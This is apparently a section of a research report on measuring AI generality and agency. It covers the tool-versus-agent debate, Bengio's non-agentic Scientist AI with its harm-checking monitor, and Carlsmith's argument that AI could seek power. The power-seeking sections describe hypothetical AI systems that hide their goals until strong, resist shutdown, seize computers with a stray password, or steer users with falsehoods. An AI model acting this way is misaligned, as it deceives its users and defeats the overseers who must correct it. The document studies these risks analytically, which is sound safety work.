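One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score. The agent *π* is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment *μ* is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two coins, and it keeps the coins if it is right.

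V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The Σ adds up the results over the infinitely many such environments that a computer could in principle simulate.

K(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(*μ*)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

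Legg and Hutter must weight environments unequally because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, the simplest way to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those first four numbers, followed by 58. An agent that expects the simple pattern will do better on average under these weights.

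In a toy version of the sum with three environments, a button game might have a complexity of 1 bit, a coin game 2 bits and a maze 3 bits, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Real environments would need far longer programs.

| | Button game (1/2) | Coin game (1/4) | Maze (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Slightly weaker generalist | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0.5 |
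| Player of two games | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

The specialist gets ½ × 1 = 0.5. The generalist gets 0.6 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛) = 0.525 and narrowly wins. If it scored only 4/7 (about 0.57) in each game, it would tie with the specialist, which can only press a button. The player that is perfect at the coin game and the maze comes last, because those environments carry less weight.

Someone who sees only the score of 0.5 therefore can't tell whether the system is good at one thing or fair at everything. Counting the tasks a system passes, in the style of Morris and colleagues, would reveal the difference, though the count depends on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.5, the generalist passes three games and the specialist passes one. At 0.7, the generalist passes none.

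With infinitely many environments, extreme specialists do much worse than in the toy version. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score very low, since chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. They compare it with a crude learner that records which action has worked best after each observation and chooses that action nine times out of ten. This learner would lose every game of chess but still score higher than Deep Blue. So a very high score does imply breadth, but a mid-range score is ambiguous.

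Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every case. Researchers can only approximate it. It also depends slightly on which programming language the shortest program uses. Legg and Hutter show that changing the language shifts complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which they say is small for reasonable choices. But even a ten-bit shift would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could easily reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

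Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the measure in 2026 only as a background idea. It lets them treat intelligence as a continuum and a superintelligence as a system far along it that is superhuman across virtually all tasks. AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't qualify because each is superhuman in a single domain. The researchers also note that the measure rises smoothly with computing power under ideal algorithms, while the abilities of actual systems may be very uneven.

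The other limitation, which matters more here, is that a system can score well only by acting. Legg and Hutter grant that something might be intelligent without having any objective, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. One of their test environments resembles a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a tiny reward, or climb for no immediate reward and then slide down for a much larger one. A system that could explain the physics of slides perfectly but never climbed would score badly.

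A commenter on *AGI safety from first principles* raised a similar worry about a child who completes an intelligence test without caring about the result. Ngo replied that Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment through the reward, so each environment is in effect a task. This partly answers the worry. A model that only answers questions could collect reward in an environment that rewards correct answers, whether or not it wants the reward. It would still fail wherever success takes exploration or several planned steps. Ngo's own definition of intelligence covers only the ability to understand how to do a task, and he discusses the motivation to do it separately.

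Everitt and colleagues see the link to action as a strength, because the measure then captures what matters for control. If two agents have incompatible goals in the same environment, the one with a much higher score will typically get its way. This is a reasonable property for a measure of danger. But anyone who describes a future AI as extremely intelligent in this sense has already assumed that it is good at pursuing goals, and hasn't shown that breadth alone would make it so.

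### Four scales and six systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems on separate 0-to-5 scales for autonomy (A), efficacy (E), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G). Three of the scales are below, where "principal" means the person the system works for.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
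| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal helps with critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that use different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the exceptions | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
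| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so it is close to what this report calls affordances. The environment may be simulated, mediated (the system affects the outside world only through people) or physical. A system that only observes scores 0. A system with constrained impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in the physical world. Intermediate impact adds one point to each of these scores, and comprehensive impact adds two.

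Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the first four systems below. The last two rows are this report's own ratings on their scales.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1 | A.3 | GC.2 | E.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | A.2 | GC.3 | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | G.3 | A.3 | GC.4 | E.3 |
| Waymo driverless car | G.2 | A.4 | GC.4 | E.4 |
| Computer worm | G.1 | A.5 | GC.1 | E.3 |
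| Late-2026 software agent | G.4 | A.4 | GC.4 | E.3 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but people start and end its games and handle technical problems. Its one goal is to win, which takes a long, complicated sequence of moves. Its efficacy is the lowest of the six because its moves affect nothing outside a simulated game. Waymo's car is more autonomous because it drives without a human at the wheel, although staff monitor it remotely and it may request their help. It balances safety, speed and comfort, and it moves through physical streets where mistakes can be irreversible. Its abilities cover driving and navigation, which are a family of related tasks.

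Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, which only returns text, higher on goal complexity than AlphaGo. They give it GC.3 because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests, even though it lacks the reasoning needed to break the hardest ones into parts. The score is little evidence of whether ChatGPT-3.5 prefers any outcome to another. On this scale, "goal complexity" partly measures how hard a job the system can handle, which is closer to performance than to goal-directedness.

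Between ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rise by one level while generality stays at G.3. Claude could operate a browser, call other programs and carry out long sequences of steps without direct supervision. The comparison illustrates how agency can grow without generality, but it is weak evidence that this happened. Claude was a newer and better model as well as one with tools, so the tools can't account for all of the gains. The generality scale is also coarse, because a model has to master most domains of human thought to leave G.3 and can improve a good deal before then without its score changing. Two researchers assigned all the scores by judgement, without running tests.

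Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a dimension of agency, though they concede that not every definition they survey explicitly includes it. They present each system as a profile and don't add up its scores. Adding them up would make ChatGPT-3.5 three points more agentic than AlphaGo, with two of those points coming from its generality. In the table here, the G column can be read as a measure of generality and the other three columns as a rough measure of agency and its reach.

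The worm gets A.5 because every lower level involves a person who directs, helps or stands ready to step in, and a worm has no such person after its release. Its single task resembles A.1, but A.1 also requires direct oversight of everything else. Its goal complexity is GC.1 because it goes straight for the next vulnerable computer, and its generality is G.1 because it can't switch to a different security flaw.

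The worm's efficacy is harder to rate because it doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of environment. The internet isn't a simulation, since nobody can reset it afterwards. The worm doesn't need people to carry out its instructions, and it doesn't move physical objects. It rates E.3 if its environment counts as mediated and it spreads widely enough to have an intermediate impact. If most of the computers it reached were already patched, it would rate E.2.

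The software agent in the last row has access to a company's live systems. It gets A.4 because it can work through an entire project alone in familiar conditions while engineers can still interrupt it. Its efficacy is E.3 for the same reasons as the worm's, since moving a payments service to a new database makes a substantial and lasting change. The Fermat agents, with their much more limited affordances, would get E.2 at most. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the general point that the same underlying model can have a very different profile with other tools or in another environment. The agent's generality depends more on the model.

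Its generality score is the least certain entry in the table. If success means matching the median skilled adult, it would score G.3, based on the view of Genewein and colleagues that current models aren't yet general enough. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel counted domains in which ChatGPT-3.5 was often wrong toward its score. By that lenient standard, a model that can write working software, prove theorems, draft contracts and explain blood tests scores G.4.

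The agent gets the same GC.4 rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although nobody could have left the 2024 model to work alone on a large project for days. GC.5 requires a system to generate its own goals without limit, and people set the goal for even the Fermat agents. The scale has no level between a system that handles several subgoals and one that generates its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves suggest a finer measure, based on how long people would need to do the tasks that a system can reliably complete.

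Across the six rows, autonomy shows no clear relation to generality. The most autonomous system is among the narrowest, and the least autonomous is one of the broader ones. Goal complexity tends to rise with generality, with Waymo's car as the main exception. Six hand-picked systems can't establish a trend, and this pattern partly follows from the definitions. To split a complicated goal into parts and pursue them, a system must be competent at those parts, which are often quite different from one another.

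## Whether a general question-answering system can stay a non-agent

ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost any topic, though it was often wrong, and it did nothing except reply. A far more capable successor might still only answer questions, without pursuing goals, or the abilities that made its answers so good might also make it an agent. If general AI can remain a question-answering system, people could get many of its benefits with much less risk of losing control of it. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether this is possible.

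### Tools that show and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the danger from superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to reshape the world to maximise a utility function, so it wanted to find one that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that an AI need not be an agent.

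His example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting or drive another way, and the program has no goal that tricking her would serve.

Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent by what it does after calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent carries out A, while a tool shows the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well. Where programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the execution with a display, and Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all modern software. Even Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its top answers with a score for each.

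Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. Its users could later let it skip human review for kinds of data collection that had gone well. Each such decision seems sensible, but enough of them would turn the tool into an agent, even though nobody had set out to build one.

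Others predicted that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but he thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI. He therefore saw the remedy as security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argued that a general tool would look much like an agent internally. It would have to model the world, work out what its user wants, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain the plan. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much the planning alone involves. Anyone can work out what a sequence of turns does to a cube, yet researchers needed about 30 years and new algorithms to produce a program that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. A tool that outdid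 humanity on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code.

Yudkowsky also saw a hidden difficulty in the display step. If Deep Blue recommended a pawn move and its user asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Developers would therefore want understandable explanations, and to pick a good one the tool must predict what the user will believe after reading it. If the tool scores explanations by how things turn out for the user, it may choose a falsehood that leads her to act well, which would be steering her even though the tool only displays text.

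Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without asking anyone. People mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with them directly. In Yudkowsky's view, designers ask for human advice only when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, which it usually doesn't.

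In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen extended this into a general argument that agents have an economic advantage because they act without waiting for a person. A trading firm whose program needs a signature for every order will lose to one whose program doesn't.

He also argued that agents learn better, because a system that can choose actions can choose what to look at next. For instance, someone trying to identify a number between 1 and 1,000 can always do it in ten yes-or-no questions if she picks each question after hearing the last answer. If she only learns whether the number is higher than others drawn at random, she will need about 1,500 answers on average. The same skill helps an AI decide which experiment to run, which database to search and how long to think. If he is right, a tool would be slower than an agent and would eventually know less.

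### Bounded services

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that there was less to gain than others thought from the most worrying kind of agent, which rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. People value AI for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, and a service that develops other services can meet demand for new ones. A large enough collection of services would be as general as any single agent. Some of them could be agents with limited tasks, but the collection as a whole need not pursue a goal.

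Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about all of these. But its task is only to turn one text into another, and it ends when the translation is finished. Drexler argues that if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power for translating, because strategic thinking about anything else would be wasted. The example separates breadth of knowledge from breadth of goals. It works less well for a service such as running a company, where the task has no obvious end and almost everything in the world affects how well it goes.

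To address Yudkowsky's worry about explanations, Drexler also proposes scoring advice by how well it would work if the client followed it. Suppose a system advises patients with high blood pressure. A strict diet works for 90% of those who follow it, but only 30% would follow it. A pill works for 60% of those who take it, and 80% would take it. If developers score the advice by what happens to patients, the pill scores 48% and the diet 27%, and the system can score higher still by learning to persuade patients. If they score each option by how well it works once followed, the diet scores higher and persuasion makes no difference. The system can then show patients both options and let them choose. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

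He also concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and dangerous agents, and that a collection of very capable services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Since many people want to build a general agent for its own sake, he expects somebody to do it unless others actively prevent it. He hopes the services will come first and help people manage the agents.

He only partly anticipated what developers have since built. The same general model now translates, writes software and explains blood tests, so abilities are less spread out across systems than he pictured. But most of the jobs people give these models end, as translation does, when the customer has the result.

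### Whether competence brings agency with it

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that agency is a set of abilities that training has to select for, and that intelligence alone won't produce it. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for machines and vice versa. Scientific reasoning might therefore be easier to build than goals and desires, which evolved in animals over a very long time. The human visual system does extremely useful processing without pursuing goals, and an AI that answers questions no human can answer might be similar.

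He also gave reasons why a general system might become an agent. A system that learns in a rich, open-ended environment will do better if it considers the long-term effects of its actions, so such training favours agency. If several kinds of training work, developers will also have commercial reasons to prefer the kind that produces the most useful agent.

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this question online. Ngo suggested that researchers could build AIs that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whether or not its programmers label the task an intellectual problem. He compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, even though training on red cars finds patterns that also work for blue ones. He thought solving hard problems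 of any kind requires searching for actions that lead to high-scoring results, so a system that masters some of them acquires much of what it needs for the rest.

Ngo offered the example of a theorem-proving AI in which one system would set problems and another would solve them. He thought the solver could far exceed any human mathematician without having goals about the world outside mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was underestimating what proofs require. Humans prove theorems with mental abilities that evolved for things like chipping hand axes and dealing with other people, so he thought it more plausible than Ngo did that skill at proofs would generalise back to those things. They also disagreed about GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, which Ngo thought could reason somewhat without being very agentic. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns,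 and he suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to produce real general intelligence.

The car comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky wanted, because it is a much stronger argument about what a question-answering system could do than about what it would pursue. It gives good reason to think that an AI able to plan a difficult proof could also plan a burglary if asked, but it doesn't show that the AI would plan one unasked. Being good at driving red cars doesn't make someone seek out blue ones, and Yudkowsky himself said that developers could perhaps align a system to refuse to drive blue cars while it kept the ability.

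Whether the system pursues anything depends largely on what its training rewards. A theorem prover steers towards a finished proof, which is a kind of outcome, but it can get there without affecting anything except the next line of the proof. Bengio and colleagues describe a more worrying case, an AI that maximises the accuracy of its predictions over the long term. Such a system only makes predictions, but its accuracy would improve if it made the world more predictable.

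Events since 2021 haven't settled the matter. In comments on a write-up by Ngo later that September, Yudkowsky said he was comfortable with the idea that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before any catastrophe, but not with the idea that one might design tiny self-assembling machines first. AI has since become very good at proofs, but the agents that have formalised large theorems, such as the Fermat team, used general-purpose models in scaffolds that let them act. Ngo had imagined a solver that did only mathematics, so the success of these agents doesn't show what that solver would have been like.

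### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues have proposed the most detailed design for a general system that stays a non-agent. Their design, Scientist AI, combines a world model, which produces theories that might explain a set of observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

Suppose a village shop sold half its usual amount of strawberries on two rainy days, with roadworks outside on both. The world model would generate possible causes, such as "rain keeps customers away" and "roadworks keep customers away". It would weight each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit of length halves the weight. If both theories fit equally well and the rain theory is two bits shorter, it gets four times the weight, or 0.8 against 0.2 if there are no other candidates.

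The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. The owner might ask whether customers will want 40 punnets tomorrow if the sun shines and the roadworks continue. If the rain theory makes this 90% likely and the roadworks theory makes it 30% likely, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A system that used only the more probable theory would have answered 0.9, which is overconfident. Real questions involve far too many theories to add up like this, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the result, using examples that the world model generates. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing it well takes a large network.

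An ordinary language model learns to continue text as its human authors would, and those authors had goals and sometimes lied. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data only as evidence that somebody wrote it. It would then try to judge whether the sentence is true by considering other reasons why a person might have written it.

The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, which is one of two features meant to keep the system from having goals. Each question starts a fresh copy, and the same question always gets the same answer. An agent needs some lasting record of what it is trying to achieve, and this system has nowhere to store one.

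Every question also has exactly one correct probability, given the world model. If that probability is 0.78, the system can't answer 0.6 to discourage the owner from buying strawberries without making an error that training would penalise. The exception is a question that contradicts itself. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both together divided by the probability of X, which is zero divided by zero if X is impossible. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, which could let the system choose answers that serve a hidden agenda, so Bengio and colleagues want to screen out such questions. A real network will also only approximate the correct probabilities. They argue that more computing power makes the approximation more accurate, whereas current models seem to become more prone to deception as their developers scale them up.

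A prediction that affects its own outcome is a harder problem. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the probability *p* that a bank will fail this month, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual chance of failure once depositors have read the forecast. An accurate forecast satisfies *p* = *f*(*p*), and more than one number may do so. If the forecast is 1%, depositors leave their money in the bank and it almost certainly survives. If the forecast is 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system that picks one of them is largely deciding whether the bank fails.

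Bengio and colleagues respond by asking the system about a world in which nobody sees its answer, for example because someone deletes it at once. The question then has a single correct probability again, and the system gains nothing by influencing events. A second copy of the system could then judge whether publishing the answer would do harm, without changing the answer.

The method does solve the problem of several accurate answers, but it predicts what would happen if nobody heard the answer, and users do hear it. For example, the system might correctly predict that a jam would form on the motorway if nobody heard the forecast, but once ten thousand drivers hear it, the jam may form on the back road instead. Users would have to work out the effect of publication themselves or ask about it separately, which brings back the original difficulty.

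Much of this was still a plan when Bengio and colleagues published it in 2025. Methods for learning weighted theories had worked only in particular domains, and only on theories short enough for a network much smaller than the largest models to generate. That June, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the approach. As a quicker first step, he and his colleagues proposed fine-tuning an existing language model to estimate how much harm an agent's proposed action could do, so that another program could block dangerous actions. Because that model would have been trained to imitate people, this version would lack the safeguards that come from training a Scientist AI from scratch.

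### Turning the system into an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent without changing anything inside it. The user would ask what an agent with a certain goal would do, carry out the answer, include the result in the next question, and repeat. A short program could automate these steps.

A shop's strawberry orders are a harmless example. The shop pays £2 for a punnet, sells it for £3, and throws away any it doesn't sell. In this simplified case, customers want either 20 punnets or 40. Ordering 20 always makes £20. Ordering 40 makes £40 if customers want them all and loses £20 if they don't, so if the probability of high demand is *p*, the expected profit from ordering 40 is 60*p* − 20. The owner writes a script that runs every evening.

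| Step | What happens | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, question | The script asks how likely high demand is tomorrow, given sun and roadworks | In the script |
| Monday, answer | The inference machine returns 0.78 | In the script |
| Monday, choice | The script compares £26.80 for 40 punnets with £20 for 20, and orders 40 | In the line that compares profits |
| Tuesday, result | Customers want only 20, and the script adds this to its sales file | In the script |
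| Tuesday, question and answer | The script asks about Wednesday and includes the new sales figure; the machine returns 0.52 | In the script |
| Tuesday, choice | Ordering 40 would now make only £11 on average, so the script orders 20 | In the line that compares profits |

The second answer is lower because a sunny day with poor sales is evidence against the rain theory. This reduces the theory's weight from 0.8 to about 0.36, which also lowers the probability of high demand.

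The inference machine has no preference about profit. If the owner cared more about avoiding waste, she could change the line in the script that compares profits, and the machine would return the same probabilities while the shop ordered differently. The machine doesn't remember Monday either. The memory is in the sales file, which the script gives to a fresh copy of the machine each time. Yet the machine and the script together have a goal, act on it without asking anyone and adjust when things go badly, so the combination is at least a modest agent by any of the usual definitions.

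A script can't make every decision in a shop by arithmetic. To automate the rest, the owner would have to ask a more open question, such as what a competent shopkeeper who wanted the highest profit this month would do next. The question now contains a goal, and the system describes what an imaginary person with that goal would do. The most likely answer might be to order less milk, or it might be to post flattering reviews under false names, if a shopkeeper who cares only about profit would do that. Bengio and colleagues warn that requests for plans can bring back the problems of goal-seeking AI, including plans that exploit loopholes in the user's safety rules.

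An agent built this way still has some advantages over one that acquired its preferences in training. The owner wrote its goal, so she can read it and change it by editing a file. She can also choose to approve each order herself. A scientist who asks for the most informative experiment, runs it and reports the result is going through the same cycle by hand, and gets much of the learning advantage that Gwern attributed to agents, but more slowly.

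Bengio and colleagues' main proposed defence is another copy of the Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a question or answer is to lead to harm and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. This could work for a company that runs the system on its own computers and sees every question. It would do little against someone who has stolen a copy and can remove the check, which is why Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures and laws. Such a person might not need to run the system in a loop as an agent, since a single answer about how to build a weapon could be enough.

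Yudkowsky had made nearly the same observation in his comments on Ngo's write-up, but he drew a different conclusion. If an AI only produces plans, a simple switch that sends its outputs to a motor makes it an agent, so he doubted that the AI had ever been very different from one. He seems right about the AI's abilities, but the danger also depends on whether someone installs the switch. An unconnected planner can mislead people or be misused, but it can't run a shop, and its makers can still decide not to connect it. Whether a general question-answering system stays a non-agent therefore depends a good deal on what the people around it do.

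### What developers have built since 2023

People have mostly turned general question-answering systems into agents. Within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, hobbyists were running it in loops, with a goal written into the text and a script to carry out its replies. These early agents often got stuck or repeated the same steps. The companies that make the models then began to train them for this kind of work and to sell software scaffolds for it.

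METR's time horizons show how quickly the results improved. In March 2025, the best model's horizon on software tasks was about an hour of skilled human work. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The increase is therefore partly due to one model, but the other two also scored about eight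 times as high as the best agent had 13 months earlier.

Gwern and the people who warned Karnofsky about a race have turned out to be largely right about incentives. If an agent takes 500 actions during a long project and a person spends a minute checking each one, the checking takes more than eight hours. The customer could have done much of the job herself in that time. The benefit of removing the person grows as tasks get longer.

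Drexler's prediction has held up better than it might seem. He argued that there was little reason to build open-ended agents that rewrite themselves, but he always expected people to want agents for limited tasks, and a freelance project is a limited task. Still, a 27-hour project leaves much more room for unexpected choices than a translation does.

The figures also show that developers can train a lot of agency into a general model. Ngo would expect this, since he thinks agency appears when training selects for it, and companies now reward models for finishing long tasks. Yudkowsky would expect it too, because he thinks the abilities develop together anyway. The two views differ about a system that nobody trained to act, and neither test includes one. Both tests measure finished work, so a system that could only answer questions would score badly however much it knew.

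The closest thing to such a system is a language model before its developers tune it. These models have become far more knowledgeable since GPT-3, but on their own they still only continue whatever text they receive. This is some evidence for Ngo's view, but it is limited because developers have got their best results in mathematics and programming by training the models further with rewards for solving problems. Nobody yet knows whether training for accuracy alone would produce an equally capable system, or whether that system would still only answer questions.

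## What the argument from power-seeking AI requires

The best-known argument that AI could cause an unintended catastrophe is about systems that seek power. In outline, people build very capable AI agents, some of them pursue goals nobody meant to give them, and those agents take power from people because power helps with almost any goal. The argument seems to require both generality and agency, but it may not require a full degree of either.

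### The premises

Ngo calls this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. People control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at these things and don't want to obey, humanity may end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, since the future of gorillas now depends mostly on what people decide. Ngo defends the claim that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

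1. People build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with what people want.
4. The AIs gain control of humanity's future.

The argument's generality requirement comes from the word "intelligent", which for Ngo means doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and its agency requirement comes from the large-scale goals.

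*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers AI systems that meet three conditions. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or strategy in business, politics or war. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model gives a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

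A Go program plans, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. An untuned language model can write a decent essay on how Napoleon came to power, but it has no plans of its own. A worm meets none of the conditions. The software agents of 2026 come much closer to meeting all of them, since they plan, find security flaws that experts had missed, and learned from text that covers how people win and lose power.

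Carlsmith requires less breadth than Ngo does. A system could meet Carlsmith's conditions while being the best hacker in the world but a mediocre chemist.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

Both versions rely on instrumental convergence, an idea developed by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Suppose one AI runs a water company for profit and another catalogues the world's beetles. Their goals have nothing in common, but neither can pursue its goal if someone switches it off, and both could do more with extra money and computers.

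Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation, self-improvement, and knowledge and control of one's environment as goals of this kind. The environment includes people, who could switch the system off. A powerful AI might therefore find it safest to stop depending on people and then prevent them from interfering. A weaker one would do better to hide its goals until it was stronger. Bengio and colleagues think people and AIs might make a mutually useful agreement, but they expect it to last only until the AI could be confident of winning a conflict.

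Ngo limits this reasoning to agents with large-scale goals. Suppose an agent does one unit of work a day and could spend 30 days acquiring enough extra computers to double its speed. If its goal covers *T* days, it gets *T* units done without the computers and 2 × (*T* − 30) if it acquires them first, so acquiring them helps only if *T* is more than 60. An agent with a ten-year goal would get almost twice as much done this way, while an agent that has to answer one email by noon would gain nothing.

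By the same arithmetic, if the agent could get the computers in five minutes, using a password somebody had left lying around, the detour would save time on any task longer than ten minutes. So small goals protect people only when getting power takes a lot of effort compared with the task. They also protect people less if the agent tries to maximise its probability of success, like the imagined customer who orders ten coffees to be surer of getting one. A little more power usually raises that probability slightly.

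### Five per cent, then more than ten

Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The rough judgements in the last two columns below are not his.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Depends on agency? | Depends on breadth? |
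|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build systems that meet the three conditions, at an affordable cost | 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes, by definition | Partly |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 | Yes | Partly |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 | Yes | Partly |
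| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do harm on the scale of a trillion dollars | 0.65 | 0.14 | Yes | Slightly |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.05 | Yes | Heavily |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.05 | No | No |

Breadth matters most for disempowerment, because people can resist in many ways and an AI would have to cope with all of them. It also makes alignment harder, because a system that does many jobs encounters more kinds of situations, and developers have to make it behave well in all of them.

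In his post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called his 5% estimate highly unstable and subjective. By May 2022, about a year after the draft, he had raised it to more than 10%.

Companies are plainly building and selling agents of roughly the kind Carlsmith had in mind, so his estimates for feasibility and incentives are out of date. Setting both to 1 and keeping his other figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.10. That is close to his revised figure, though he may have reached it another way.

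In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks the method may push readers towards low estimates, because it asks whether every event in a series of bad events will happen. One could ask instead whether people will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes five successes, each with an 85% chance. The chance of all five is about 44%, so people are more likely than not to stay exposed to the danger, even though each step is likely to succeed. The choice of which events to include can therefore affect the result as much as the probabilities assigned to them.

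### Taking agency away

An AI that knew more than any person about every subject but only answered questions would satisfy Ngo's premise about intelligence but not his others. Without goals, it couldn't have large-scale goals or goals that conflict with ours, and it wouldn't take control of anything to achieve them. In Carlsmith's version, only the judgement about how bad disempowerment would be still holds. The feasibility factor is zero because his definition requires systems that plan, so the whole product is zero.

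The world might still be dangerous if a general AI system lacked agency. Somebody could ask the system for a weapon, which would be misuse. A company could wrap it in a script, as the shop owner did to order strawberries, but the combined system would then have agency. An AI can also gain power without aiming at it, but that isn't power-seeking.

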